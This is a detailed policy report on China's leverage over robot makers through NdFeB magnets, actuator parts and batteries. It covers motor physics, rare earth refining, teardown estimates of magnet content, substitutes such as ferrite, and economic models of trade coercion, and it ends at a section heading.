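# Magnets, Actuators and Batteries as Bargaining Power over Advanced Robots

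## How a robot joint works and how its magnets are made

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a humanoid robot, a four-legged robot or a drone. In most current designs, an actuator moves each joint. It combines an electric motor with gearing, bearings, sensors and drive electronics, and a battery powers it. The strongest compact motors contain permanent magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron (NdFeB magnets). Chinese factories make more than 90% of high-performance NdFeB magnets, and Chinese firms also make many of the other parts.

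A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that one state can stop the flow. Controlling one may give a state leverage, meaning what it can obtain from another state by threatening to withhold something. The question is how much leverage China's position in magnets, actuators and batteries gives it over other countries' robots, and how long that leverage can last while those countries build their own plants. The answer matters for AI safety as well as trade. Rival states may want to coordinate on safety, through agreements or working channels that limit dangers from AI, including AI in machines, and depending on one another's parts could make such agreements easier or harder to reach.

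Governments treat embodied AI as strategic because it could let a country manufacture labour and military capacity. *Embodied AI* (2026), from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, reports that China's annual government work report for 2025 included the technology and that the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, lists it as a top "new industry track". A separate strategy, AI Plus, describes robots as one of the "intelligent terminals" that will carry AI through the economy. MERICS links these plans to a shrinking workforce, gaps in state surveillance and the modernisation of the armed forces. It also warns that European firms could lose this market much as they lost ground in electric cars. In the same Five-Year Plan, the government promises to "continuously enhance competitive advantages in rare earths", as translated in Sanderson's *China and Rare Earth Supply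 Chains* (2026) for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. Much of this has yet to happen. China built about 12,800 humanoids in 2025, roughly 90% of the world total, compared with 556,000 industrial robots, and the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, rated humanoids in factories as half as efficient as people.

### From battery to limb

The knee of a humanoid robot gets its power from a pack of lithium-ion cells. One cell gives a little under four volts, so designers wire a dozen or more in series to reach around fifty. Car makers have a head start with batteries. MERICS notes that the GoMate robot from the Chinese car maker GAC runs on batteries derived from electric vehicles.

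The battery supplies direct current, but the motor needs alternating current in three sets of copper windings. The drive electronics convert it using transistor switches that turn on and off many thousands of times a second. A small processor times the switches so that each winding gets the right current at the right moment. The timing depends on the angle of the motor's shaft, which is measured by a sensor called an encoder.

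In the usual design, the windings sit in a fixed ring and the permanent magnets on the rotor, the part that turns. Current in the windings creates a magnetic field that pulls the magnets round, and the electronics keep shifting the field so that it stays ahead of them. The torque, or turning force, is close to proportional to the current: T = K × I, where K grows with the strength of the magnets' field. The heat in the windings is I² × R, where R is their electrical resistance. For a given torque, the heat therefore falls with the square of K, so magnets that double the field through the windings cut the heat to a quarter.

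That matters more in a leg than in a factory machine, since the leg has to carry its own motors. Holding a crouch is hard on a robot's knee motor, which must push without turning. It does no mechanical work, so all the power it draws becomes heat. Other motor types either use current to magnetize the rotor or do without rotor magnetism, and they are generally larger or hotter for the same torque. *Rare Earth Elements* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the energy saving from rare earth magnet motors at 20–40% compared with ordinary ones.

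Heat also lowers an NdFeB magnet's coercivity, its resistance to losing its magnetisation, and the field from the windings can then permanently demagnetise part of it. Manufacturers add small amounts of dysprosium or terbium to raise coercivity. The best grades withstand about 230°C, according to the IEA. Dysprosium and terbium are heavy rare earths, which are scarcer than the light ones, and most of the problems in the supply chain stem from them.

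A small motor produces speed more readily than torque, so most joints need a reducer, a compact gear that lowers speed and raises torque. A 50:1 reducer, for example, turns a motor's 2 newton-metres at 3,000 revolutions a minute into about 100 newton-metres at 60 revolutions a minute, before friction. Some designs instead push the limb with a planetary roller screw, in which a ring of threaded rollers between a screw and its nut converts rotation into strong straight-line motion. If the nut advances 5 millimetres per turn, a torque of 1 newton-metre yields about 1,250 newtons before friction, enough to lift about 125 kilograms. The rollers spread the load across many threads, which helps the screw survive the shock of each footfall. Drones usually need neither device because their motors drive the propellers directly.

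A second encoder, on the output side of the gears, measures the limb's position, and many joints also measure force. The controller compares these readings with the commanded movement and corrects the current, hundreds or thousands of times a second.

### From ore to magnet

The rare earths are 17 metallic elements. They are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust, but ore worth mining is less common, and the elements come mixed together. The light rare earths include neodymium and praseodymium, which make up most of the rare earth content of a magnet. The light elements come mainly from hard-rock minerals such as bastnaesite, mined at Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia and Mountain Pass in California, and monazite, mined at Mount Weld in Australia. These ores contain very little of the heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium. By Sanderson's figures, neodymium makes up about 12% of the rare earths in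 average bastnaesite and dysprosium 0.03%, a ratio of 400 to 1.

The reason is that ions get slightly smaller along the rare earth series, and the crystals of bastnaesite and monazite accommodate the larger ions of the lighter elements. The heavy elements collect in the mineral xenotime and, above all, in ion-adsorption clays. These clays form where granite weathers and releases its rare earths, whose ions cling to the surface of clay particles. Miners can wash the ions off with a salt solution, without crushing or high heat. This is cheap, but pumping the solution straight into a hillside can contaminate soil and groundwater for years. The IEA reports such clays across southern China and in Myanmar, Laos, Malaysia, Brazil and Madagascar.

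Mining dysprosium always brings up lanthanum and cerium too, which sell for very little, so a high dysprosium price does not by itself raise dysprosium output much. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), a US Geological Survey data sheet, lists neodymium oxide at $73 a kilogram in 2025 and lanthanum oxide at $1. The companion sheet, *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026), lists dysprosium oxide at $239 and terbium oxide at $1,010.

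Plants crush and mill hard-rock ore, concentrate its minerals by flotation, and treat them chemically to produce a mixed rare earth compound. Clay solutions need fewer steps to reach this point. The next step, separating the rare earths from one another, is the hardest chemically. Rare earths differ mainly in the electrons of an inner shell that takes little part in chemical bonds. Nearly all form ions with the same charge, and the ions shrink by only about 1% from one element to the next. Plants use this size difference in solvent extraction. They mix the watery solution with an oily liquid that binds smaller ions slightly more strongly, let the two liquids settle apart, and repeat.

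A rough calculation shows why they repeat it so often. Suppose each stage multiplies the ratio of two neighbouring elements by 1.5, which is realistic for a close pair. To deliver both at 99.9% purity, the line must take the ratio from 1:999 at one end to 999:1 at the other, a change of about a millionfold. Because 1.5 to the 34th power is nearly a million, even an ideal line needs about 34 stages. A working line needs many more, because that figure applies only when operators feed almost all the product back in. Each line also splits the mixture into only two groups, so a plant producing several pure elements needs several lines. Sanderson puts the total at up to hundreds of stages.

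Furnaces turn the resulting oxide powders into metal, typically by passing current through a bath of molten salt. Workers then melt the metal with iron and boron and cast it into thin flakes. Mills grind the flakes to grains a few thousandths of a millimetre across. A press compacts the powder inside a strong magnetic field, which lines up the grains so that their magnetism points the same way. A furnace then sinters the powder at roughly 1,000°C, fusing the grains into a dense block without melting them completely. The maker cuts the block to shape, coats it against rust and magnetises it. Bonded magnets, which mix the powder with plastic, are cheaper and weaker.

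A magnet starts to lose its magnetisation at the surfaces of its grains, so makers can protect it with less heavy rare earth by concentrating the metal there instead of mixing it through the whole alloy. In this technique, called grain boundary diffusion, they coat a finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heat it until the metal seeps in along the grain boundaries. The IEA reports that patents cover much of the technique and that only one company outside China supplies the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese cost.

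### China's share at each stage

China's share rises along the magnet supply chain. Published figures for its share of mining differ by almost ten percentage points because Johnston counts all rare earths, while the IEA counts only the four that matter for magnets.

| Stage | China's share of world output | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining, all rare earths | about 69% (270,000 of 390,000 tonnes) | 2025 | Johnston |
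| Mining, four magnet elements | 60% | 2024 | IEA |
| Refining, four magnet elements | 91% | 2024 | IEA |
| Refining, rare earths | 85% | 2025 | IEA |
| Bonded magnets | 80% (about 45% two decades earlier) | 2024 | IEA |
| Sintered magnets | 94% (about 50% in 2005) | 2024 | IEA |

The mining figures are the least certain. Johnston's figure for China is a production quota, which leaves out undocumented mining, and Beijing did not publish its quota for 2025. The drop in China's share of refining is recent and looks real. IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), published in July, attributes it to new American projects and higher output in Malaysia. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a Bank of Finland summary of the same IEA outlook, gives 84%.

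Sanderson writes that China's share of mining has fallen over the past decade while its share of the later stages has grown. Policy contributed a good deal to both changes. Beijing has capped mining with quotas since 2006, initially to protect the southern clays, and it closed most mines there because of pollution and illegal digging. Meanwhile, Mountain Pass in the United States, Mount Weld in Australia and mines in Myanmar added to the supply of ore from outside China. Johnston puts 2025 mine production at 51,000 tonnes in the United States and 29,000 tonnes in Australia.

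Chinese policy also favors making magnets in China. Chinese prices for rare earths include a 13% value-added tax, which a Chinese magnet maker can reclaim when it exports the finished magnet. A foreign competitor that buys the same oxide or metal gets no refund. The Australian miner Lynas estimated in 2022 that this left magnet makers outside China paying 13–20% more for their material, and some foreign companies moved production to China in the 2010s. Beijing has also restricted exports of processing technology since at least 2002, and it offers cheap energy, land and research grants. Chinese magnet makers also benefit from scale and from a dense network of firms that build the furnaces, grinders and presses. Japan made nearly half the world's sintered magnets in 2005 and about 5% in 2024. A new mine in another country therefore does little to reduce China's control over supply if its ore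 still has to go to a Chinese separation plant and a Chinese magnet factory.

### The ore from Myanmar

China depends on neighbouring countries for heavy rare earths because its own southern clay deposits are depleted. The IEA estimates that Myanmar mined over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, and that Myanmar and China together mined about 83%. The figures for Myanmar are rough, since the trade is largely informal and Johnston has to infer the country's output from Chinese import records. In the first ten months of 2025, Myanmar supplied 52% of China's imports of rare earth raw materials, and Laos and the United States supplied 24% each, according to figures Sanderson cites. The American supply ended when MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine, stopped shipping ore to China that year. China's total rare earth imports fell by 24% in 2025, to 101,062 tonnes.

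Most of the Burmese mines lie in Kachin State, on the Chinese border. In late October 2024 the Kachin Independence Army, a rebel force at war with Myanmar's military, seized key mining areas and then put a 20% levy on exports. By March 2025 monthly shipments had dropped to just over 300 tonnes, 89% less than a year earlier. China closed border gates in retaliation, but trade recovered quickly in April, during talks with the rebels. In October China agreed to reopen the gates to normal trade. So a militia could interrupt China's supply of heavy rare earths, though not for long. Sanderson suggests that Beijing may have restricted its own heavy rare earth exports in April 2025 partly to keep scarce material at home. If so, the restrictions were less purely political than they appeared from abroad.

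In November, a week after the State Department published a strategy for gaining access to Myanmar's rare earth mines, Wongcha-um and Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Myanmar lobbies US to invest in its rare earths sector* that the country's military-led government is pressing the United States to invest in them. The sums are small so far. The strategy aims for at least three deals worth more than $5 million each, according to China Money Network's *Myanmar Pushes Rare Earth Investment as China Dominates Critical Minerals* (2026). The bigger obstacle is that the main mines are held by the Kachin Independence Army, which has Beijing's backing, rather than by the government. American plants could not have handled much of the ore in any case, since Johnston found none producing heavy rare earths at a sustained commercial scale in 2025.

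The mines also face pressure from Thailand, where northern residents fear for their rivers. CNA's *Thailand to issue ban on exports of chemicals* (2026) reported in late November that the Thai government would stop exports of chemicals used in Myanmar's rare earth mining. The ban probably matters less in Kachin, which can get its chemicals from China, than at newer mines such as those by the Kok River in Shan State, upstream of Thailand.

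## Parts counts and engineering limits: what a robot needs and what could replace it

The best public evidence on what a humanoid robot contains comes from teardowns, usually of the G1, a 35-kilogram, 1.32-metre robot from the Chinese company Unitree. Wallstreetcn's *Hardcore Teardown of Unitree G1 Robot* (2026) gives the parts list from analysts at the broker China Post Securities, who dismantled the basic version. The parts cost about 41,600 yuan (roughly $6,000), and the robot sells for 85,000 yuan. The 23 joints make up two thirds of the parts cost and, at 17.25 kilograms, about half of the weight. The small battery stores 0.42 kilowatt-hours, weighs 2.5 kilograms and lasts one to two hours.

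*China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) estimates that the G1's parts cost $8,976, 50% more than the previous estimate. It assumes a selling price of $27,300, so the figure is probably for a better-equipped version. It also estimates that actuators make up 50–70% of a humanoid's parts cost. *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026), a trade study by humanoid.guide, gives 40–60% for full-size robots with 28 to 44 actuators, and attributes the range to differences in which components analysts count as part of an actuator.

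The public numbers for Tesla's Optimus are estimates. *人形机器人进程加速，磁材+组件迎来百亿级空间赛道* (王 and 曹, 2025), a note for the Chinese broker Huafu Securities, puts the cost of parts at 179,500 yuan (about $25,000), with joints and hands making up 61%. It counts 30 large motors, 16 that turn a joint and 14 that move a limb by driving a screw, plus 12 small motors in the hands. At its unit prices, the large motors cost 45,000 yuan, the 14 roller screws 14,000 yuan and the 16 reducers 11,200 yuan.

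Motor counts will probably rise. Adamas Intelligence's *What Boston Dynamics' Atlas reveals about the future of NdFeB magnet demand* puts today's average at 30–40 motors per robot and forecasts a rise towards 78, its count of the joints in a human body. The newest Atlas already has 56 independent movements. Adamas sells forecasts of magnet demand, so its projection warrants some caution.

### Where the magnet figures come from

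Published figures for the weight of the magnets in one robot range from 1.3 to 4.5 kilograms, but none of those traced for this report came from weighing the magnets.

王 and 曹 calculate that a humanoid needs 2–4 kilograms of NdFeB, based on 40 or more servo motors with 50–100 grams each. They also give 3.5 kilograms for Optimus, without a derivation. Argus Media, a commodity news service, gives 3.5–4 kilograms and attributes it to "industry estimates". In *Tesla could capture half the humanoid robot market in the US*, Adamas Intelligence expects 36,700 robots to need 100–150 tonnes in 2027, or 2.7–4.1 kilograms each. A columnist in Electronic Design's *The Attraction in Biomimetic Robots?* guessed that Optimus carries about as much magnet as a Tesla Model S, some 8 pounds (3.6 kilograms). The estimates agree well, but they would also agree if analysts had borrowed from one another.

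The 1.3-kilogram figure looks low because it covers only two of the metals in a magnet. It comes from the bank Morgan Stanley, and Value the Markets' *Are Humanoids the Next Rare Earth Demand Shock?* reports it as the weight of neodymium and praseodymium, which make up a bit over a quarter of a magnet. In *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, an analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, Alden calculates that 4.5 kilograms of magnet contain about 1.3 kilograms of those two metals. The lowest and highest published figures are therefore nearly the same estimate. Alden estimates that a robot needs 2–4.5 kilograms of magnet, with highly geared robots at the bottom of the range and lightly geared ones at the top.

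Weighing the magnets during a teardown could settle the matter, but neither of these two teardowns gives a magnet mass. Simplexity's *Unitree Go2 Motor Teardown* counted 42 magnets in a joint from Unitree's robot dog, in a housing 96 millimetres across and 40 deep. *Deep Dismantling of Unitree G1 Knee Joint Actuator*, by the connector maker Amass, reports 16 magnetic poles and a mass of about 1 kilogram for the whole knee joint.

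As a rough check, a ring of magnets 80 millimetres across, 15 long and 2 thick would fit in the dog's motor and weigh about 57 grams, within the 50–100 gram rule. At 50–100 grams per joint, the G1's 23 joints would need 1.2–2.3 kilograms of magnets, or 7–13% of the joints' weight. That leaves plausible room for copper, steel, gears and housing, whereas 4 kilograms would be nearly a quarter of the weight. A small humanoid probably needs less than 2 kilograms of magnets and a full-size one perhaps 3 or 4.

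### One million robots against world output

World output of NdFeB magnets also has to be estimated. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* states that ten billion robots would use 186 times current yearly production. The firm's other forecast implies 2.7–4.1 kilograms of magnets per robot, which puts yearly production between 150,000 and 220,000 tonnes. The Chinese producers that 王 and 曹 tabulate had 203,500 tonnes of capacity planned for 2025, which is the same order of magnitude. The table below assumes output of 200,000 tonnes and compares robots with electric cars, whose motors used about 30,100 tonnes in 2025 by Alden's calculation.

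| Magnet per robot | One million robots | Share of world output | Compared with electric cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 kg (the misread figure) | 1,300 t | 0.7% | 4% |
| 2 kg | 2,000 t | 1.0% | 7% |
| 3.5 kg | 3,500 t | 1.8% | 12% |
| 4.5 kg | 4,500 t | 2.3% | 15% |

Even the amount in the last row is modest, and a million robots a year is more than fifty times what the industry makes now. Estimates of 2025 output range from about 14,000 humanoids, based on MERICS's figure for China, to nearly 18,000, according to the market researcher IDC. At 2–4.5 kilograms of magnets each, those robots contained 30–80 tonnes in total, which a few shipping containers could carry.

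A general Chinese cut in magnet exports would therefore fall mostly on carmakers and other large buyers, and China would lose far more in sales than hitting robot makers is worth to it. Raising the price would not single out robots either. At the US Geological Survey's 2025 prices, the rare earths in 3.5 kilograms of magnet cost about $100. If that rose tenfold, the extra $900 would add less than 4% to the Huafu estimate for Optimus. Akimitsu's study of concentration in AI's supply chain (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) makes the general point that when an input is a small part of a product's cost, the danger is losing the input, not paying more for it.

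A government that wants to deny magnets to robot makers while still supplying carmakers has to know who will use each shipment. This requires end-user licensing, in which the exporter names the final user and purpose before the goods leave. Licensing can single out one robot company, but it is hard to enforce because robot makers need so little. A company making a thousand humanoids a year needs 2–4.5 tonnes of magnets, which it could stockpile in a storeroom or buy inside finished motors from a firm in a third country.

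### What a weaker magnet costs

The torque of a motor follows from a short piece of geometry. The magnets' field and the current in the windings together produce a sideways force on each square centimetre of the rotor's surface. Call that force per unit area σ. A rotor of radius r and length L has a curved surface of 2πrL, and the force acts at a distance r from the axis, so:

T = σ × 2πrL × r = 2σ × πr²L = 2σV

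V is the rotor's volume. σ is roughly proportional to the field times the current packed around the rotor, so a designer with a weaker magnet can compensate by enlarging the rotor or pushing more current through the windings. The heat in the windings grows with the square of the current.

Ferrite, the cheap ceramic in refrigerator magnets, contains no rare earths but has about a third of the field of NdFeB, so a ferrite motor would need three times the rotor volume to produce the same torque at the same current. The alternative is to use more current, and Simplexity's measurements of the robot dog's motor can be used to estimate the extra heat. Suppose the joint has to hold 10 newton-metres, about what it takes to hold 5 kilograms at 20 centimetres from the axis. The 6.22:1 gearing reduces this to 1.6 newton-metres at the motor. The motor produces 0.26 newton-metres per ampere, so it draws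 about 6 amperes, and its winding resistance of 0.66 ohms turns 25 watts into heat. If ferrite cut the field to a third, the current would triple and the heat would rise ninefold to around 225 watts, too much for a joint with a case smaller than a family-size tin of tuna to shed for long.

The designer can compensate by tripling the gear ratio, to about 19:1. The motor then has to supply only a third of the torque, so the current and the heat return to their original levels. The weaker field also induces less opposing voltage as the motor spins, so the motor can turn three times as fast on the same battery and the limb keeps its speed. In theory the ferrite joint matches the original, but it has more friction in the gears and more losses in the fast-spinning iron. The rotor's inertia, as felt at the limb, is also nine times larger, because it grows with the square of the gear ratio. Each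 footfall therefore hits the gear teeth harder, and the controller detects contact less accurately from the motor current. Ferrite is also easier to demagnetise in the cold, unlike NdFeB, which resists demagnetisation best at low temperatures.

Designers mix these remedies. Alden estimates that ferrite motors weigh about 30% more for the same torque and also tend to be larger, which it considers acceptable in most joints but not in hands, where there is no spare room. If motors make up half the weight of the G1's joints, switching to ferrite would add about 2.6 kilograms, as much as the battery weighs, to a robot whose arm can lift 2 kilograms. The legs would then need more torque to carry the extra weight. The 30% figure is for motors in general, so the penalty for a walking robot might be smaller or larger.

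Adamas Intelligence mentions iron nitride as a newer candidate but gives no test results. It needs no rare earths and could in theory produce a stronger field than NdFeB. However, its coercivity is low, so the motor windings could demagnetise it at peak torque. It would have to be shown to work in a loaded joint before it could count as a substitute.

Motors without permanent magnets work well in cars, whose motors, unlike a robot's, seldom have to exert torque while stationary. Alden therefore expects these motors to help robots indirectly, by replacing magnet motors in cars and freeing magnets for robots. Fortune reports Elon Musk saying that Tesla "on the whole" does not need the magnets, but that its Optimus robot does, for arm motors that must fit in a small space without overheating. According to humanoid.guide, permanent-magnet motors have beaten stepper, induction and switched reluctance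 motors outright in humanoids. Hydraulics, which drove the old Atlas, have nearly disappeared from humanoids too.

Designers can cut the amount of NdFeB in a robot by perhaps half with gearing, and by more with ferrite in the large joints, but these changes add weight, reduce shock resistance and take time to design. They are much more useful to a company with a year or two to prepare than to one whose shipment has just failed to arrive.

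### Do robot joints need dysprosium?

China's April 2025 export rules cover magnets that contain dysprosium or terbium. If a robot's joints ran cool enough to use magnets without either element, those magnets would fall outside the rules.

Robot joints can overheat. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the first Unitree G1 robots could hold 2 kilograms at arm's length for only a few seconds, and that they needed about half an hour to recover after holding a load with bent arms for a few minutes. Unitree has since improved the windings and cooling, and the robot can now hold 5 kilograms at arm's length for about a minute. Wallstreetcn lists overheating among the G1's main weaknesses for industrial work, since most of its joints have no fan. But neither source gives the temperature of the magnets, and a joint may shut down to protect its electronics or the insulation on its copper rather than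 its magnets.

Alden estimates that a robot contains 35–79 grams of dysprosium, based on a motor catalogue. The copper in robot joint motors from Kollmorgen, an American maker, can reach 155°C. The magnets run cooler, which suggests the H and SH grades, usable up to 120°C and 150°C. These contain 28 and 42 grams of dysprosium per kilogram respectively, according to a US Department of Energy table, though grain boundary diffusion can halve that. Alden notes that robot makers do not disclose their grades and that a shift of one grade would change the estimate by up to 50%. The estimate is the weakest step in the argument linking robots to export licences because it rests on one supplier's catalogue.

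A robot's tasks probably matter more than its design. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) collects measurements of human joints and scales them to a 75-kilogram body. Walking takes 35–95 newton-metres at the knee, and repeated lifting from the floor takes 225–255 at the knee or hip. The same motor would produce about fourteen times as much heat in the middle of the lifting range as in the middle of the walking range. Some full-size Chinese robots can reach the lifting torques at their peak: 王 and 曹 list 300 newton-metres for Fourier's GR1 and 360 for Unitree's H1. Others fall well short. The strongest actuator in the humanoid with wheeled legs described in *X2-N* (2026) weighs 990 grams and peaks at 120 newton-metres.

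A robot that walks around a shop greeting customers could probably use magnets with little or no heavy rare earth. One that lifts boxes all day exposes its magnets to high temperature and a strong opposing field together, the combination that demagnetises NdFeB. Its maker could use thicker magnets, better cooling or software that limits torque, but these add expense or reduce performance. In present designs, dysprosium or terbium looks close to necessary for heavy work.

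Robots' demand for rare earths is small by the standards of the car industry. Alden calculates that one electric car uses as much heavy rare earth as 1.2 robots, because car motors run hotter, and that the world would have to build 26 million humanoids a year to match the demand from electric cars. Ten million robots would need about 12% of the heavy rare earths sold in 2024, and some 9,000 tonnes of the light rare earths neodymium and praseodymium, a tenth of 2024 sales. Robots thus rely more on light rare earths than cars do, and miners outside China already produce those.

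### Who makes the other parts

China makes more than 90% of the magnets, but its position in other parts is uneven. In 2025 it was importing about 70% of its precision actuators and 90% of its ball screws, a simpler relative of the roller screw, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The Body Problem's *Sinew*, an essay based on trade data and company filings, cites these figures. The table shows who leads in each part.

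| Part | Leading suppliers | China's position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain-wave reducers | Harmonic Drive (Japan), about 85% of the world market | Leaderdrive has roughly tripled its share at home since 2018 | The Body Problem |
| Special ball screws for precise positioning | Schaeffler (Germany), THK and NSK (Japan), together 90% | Heavy importer | MERICS |
| Planetary roller screws | A few European firms | Several firms adding capacity | humanoid.guide |
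| Bearings | Schaeffler, NSK, SKF (Sweden), Timken (US) | A firm in Luoyang supplies the G1 | 王 and 曹; Wallstreetcn |
| Small motors for hands | Maxon and Portescap (Switzerland), Faulhaber (Germany) | New entrants such as Moons' and Zhaowei | 王 and 曹; MERICS |
| Battery cells | CATL, EVE Energy, Sunwoda (China) | Strong | MERICS |
| Onboard AI computers | Nvidia (US) | Rockchip in cheaper models | MERICS; Wallstreetcn |

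The commission's import figures describe robots in general, including factory arms that must repeat a movement to a fraction of a millimetre. They fit the G1 poorly, because it is almost entirely Chinese apart from an Intel camera. The G1 is a light robot for researchers and performers, and Unitree designed it to avoid the difficult parts.

The choice of reducer affects how much magnet a robot needs. A strain-wave reducer works by flexing a thin steel cup thousands of times an hour, and making one takes about 13 steps, including hours of heat treatment and cutting to within microns. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that Harmonic Drive took decades to perfect the process and that Leaderdrive, after more than twenty years, still trails it in reliability, though its reducers sometimes cost a third as much. Unitree chose low-ratio planetary gears, which many workshops can cut on ordinary machines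 and which cost up to 80% less, but they require a larger motor with more magnet in it. Alden finds that Chinese humanoids tend towards big motors and light gearing, and Western ones towards small motors and strain-wave gears. Each side uses more of what it can buy easily. A magnet cut-off would push Western designers further towards strain-wave gears, and so towards parts from Japan and Germany.

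Roller screws are harder to design around, at least in legs that carry heavy loads. humanoid.guide argues that supplying them depends on being able to do a single grinding operation. That operation is most likely grinding the thread inside the nut, where a small wheel has to reach into a narrow bore and stay accurate as it wears. European firms have long been the only ones doing this, but Chinese firms are now building capacity quickly.

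Sellers of grinding machines therefore have some influence too. The Body Problem found that Germany, Taiwan and Japan are the top three sources of American grinding machine imports by value, ahead of China, and that American factories make about $1.1 billion worth a year. However, about 99% of the imported units are simple sharpening machines, so these figures are weak evidence about the supply of the specialised thread grinders that roller screws need. China is exposed too, since Fanuc and Mitsubishi of Japan and Siemens of Germany hold 69% of its market for computer-controlled machine tools.

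Batteries give China less leverage over robots than its strength in cells suggests. A million robots with the G1's pack would need 0.42 gigawatt-hours, about the same as 7,000 electric cars with 60-kilowatt-hour batteries. Korean and Japanese cell makers could easily supply that. InvestMETS's *Robots join critical minerals queue* quotes a much larger Morgan Stanley estimate of 1–3.1 kilograms of lithium per robot. A kilowatt-hour takes about 100 grams of lithium metal, so each robot would need a pack of 10–30 kilowatt-hours, enough for a small car. The bank was probably counting lithium carbonate, which weighs about five times as much as the lithium in it.

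China depends on the United States most for robots' onboard computers. MERICS reports that most leading Chinese humanoid makers use Nvidia products in some way. UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first to receive Nvidia's latest robot computer, the Jetson Thor. Many makers also train their robots in Nvidia's simulators, because practising movements in software is cheaper than damaging robots. American export controls have so far focused on data-centre chips and largely spared these smaller computers. The smaller computers have fairly little memory bandwidth and cannot be linked together to train large models, but MERICS warns that Washington's attitude could change as they become more powerful.

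A US ban on Nvidia exports to China would hurt China's plans for more capable robots more than its current robot sales. The basic G1 walks and balances using a Rockchip processor that performs about 6 trillion AI operations a second. The research version adds an Nvidia module that performs 100 trillion. Robots use the extra capacity to interpret a scene and decide what to do with their hands, as the government's plans for factories and care homes require. Baidu, Alibaba and the carmaker XPeng are working on replacements. Some of Nvidia's software, including the Isaac Lab training tools, is open source, so Washington could stop new versions from reaching China but could hardly take back the copies already there.

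### Are these parts like advanced chips?

Many in Washington compare robot parts with advanced chips, where a few firms can hold up an entire industry. The comparison is fair on concentration alone. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, which reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, advanced chip packaging 8,100 and rare earth processing, counted by country, also 8,100. Harmonic Drive's 85% share puts strain-wave reducers above 7,200. Three equal firms with 90% of the special ball screws would score 2,700.

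The index measures how few suppliers there are, but what happens if one refuses to sell matters just as much to a buyer. Chipmakers have no other way to print the smallest circuits, while robot makers can choose a different gear, and Unitree has built its business on doing so. Harmonic Drive also has factories in Massachusetts and Germany, so no single government controls all its output. The Body Problem concludes that American robot makers mostly face a gap in cost and scale. Its main example is Tesla, which reportedly buys actuator assemblies for Optimus from the Chinese firms Sanhua and Tuopu although Japanese and European parts are available. Tesla has not confirmed the arrangement. The two Chinese firms in turn buy many of their precision components from Japan and Europe.

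That conclusion fits light robots better than heavy-duty ones. *Renaissance of hardware*, from the German manufacturing research institute Fraunhofer IPA, finds that actuators, gears, batteries and sensors for humanoids only partly meet industrial requirements for robustness and service life. As robots move from stage demonstrations to production lines, the best reducers, ground screws and heat-resistant magnets become harder to replace, and these parts have the fewest makers. Magnets with heavy rare earths and ground roller screws are probably the most like chips, because a newcomer needs years of practice with the process as well as the machines.

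Buying from a friendly supplier can also hide a dependency without ending it. In *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain*, Bethel, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out that no one currently winds humanoid robot motors in the United States, even for robots assembled there, and that diversifying only the first tier of suppliers can be misleading. The German company Schaeffler has agreed to supply a seven-digit number of joint actuators to Humanoid, a London robot maker, covering more than half of its demand until 2031. But The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet* notes that an actuator assembled in Herzogenaurach, Schaeffler's home town, would still contain a magnet refined in China.

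## Economic models of coercion: when a supplier's threat works

The Chinese magnet in a German actuator gives Beijing leverage only if the threat of withholding such magnets would change what someone in Europe does. Economists have studied such threats since 1945, when Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. Hirschman argued that trade strengthens a state by supplying goods that an army can use and by making its partners dependent, so that it can threaten to stop trading. He called the second the influence effect. It grows with how much the partner gains from the trade, how long and painful adjusting to its loss would be, and how many people in the partner country live off the trade and will press their government to protect it.

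Hirschman's main example was Germany in the 1930s. By 1938 it bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's trade, so a break in trade would have crippled Bulgaria but barely affected Germany. Hirschman advised small countries to spread their trade among many partners, and devised what is now the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure whether they did. Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian, recalls that Hirschman's book received one brief summary in a political science journal and was then neglected. Economists have since returned to it. Harvard Gazette's *when global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports on a test of the book's predictions by Ernest Liu of Princeton and David Yang of Harvard. They find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, and that the United States has less than the size of its economy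 would suggest.

### Small trade flows and central hubs

Magnets make up a tiny part of any country's imports, so total trade is a poor guide to how much a country depends on them. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) makes the same point about weapons, where a small trade flow can matter a lot if it contains a certified part with no near-term substitute. Even when a factory elsewhere makes a similar part, the buyer has to test and approve it before using it.

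Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, shifted attention from pairs of countries to networks. Firms seeking efficiency tend to route their business through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). The paper's main case is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. It served about 500 firms in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions by 2016.

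To use a hub on its territory for coercion, a state also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States could obtain information from internet companies on its soil, but it had no institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off. China is well placed in magnets because the factories are on its territory and it has an export licensing system. Licences also produce a small panopticon effect, because exporters who have to name the final user tell the government which foreign companies are building robots and roughly how many they are building.

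A robot maker can change its magnet supplier alone, whereas a bank that leaves SWIFT needs thousands of other banks to leave with it. Farrell and Newman's theory excludes goods that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure. Magnets need no shared infrastructure, but they have few suppliers outside China. Dependence on them should be easier to escape than dependence on SWIFT, but only once other factories exist.

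### What a dominant supplier can demand

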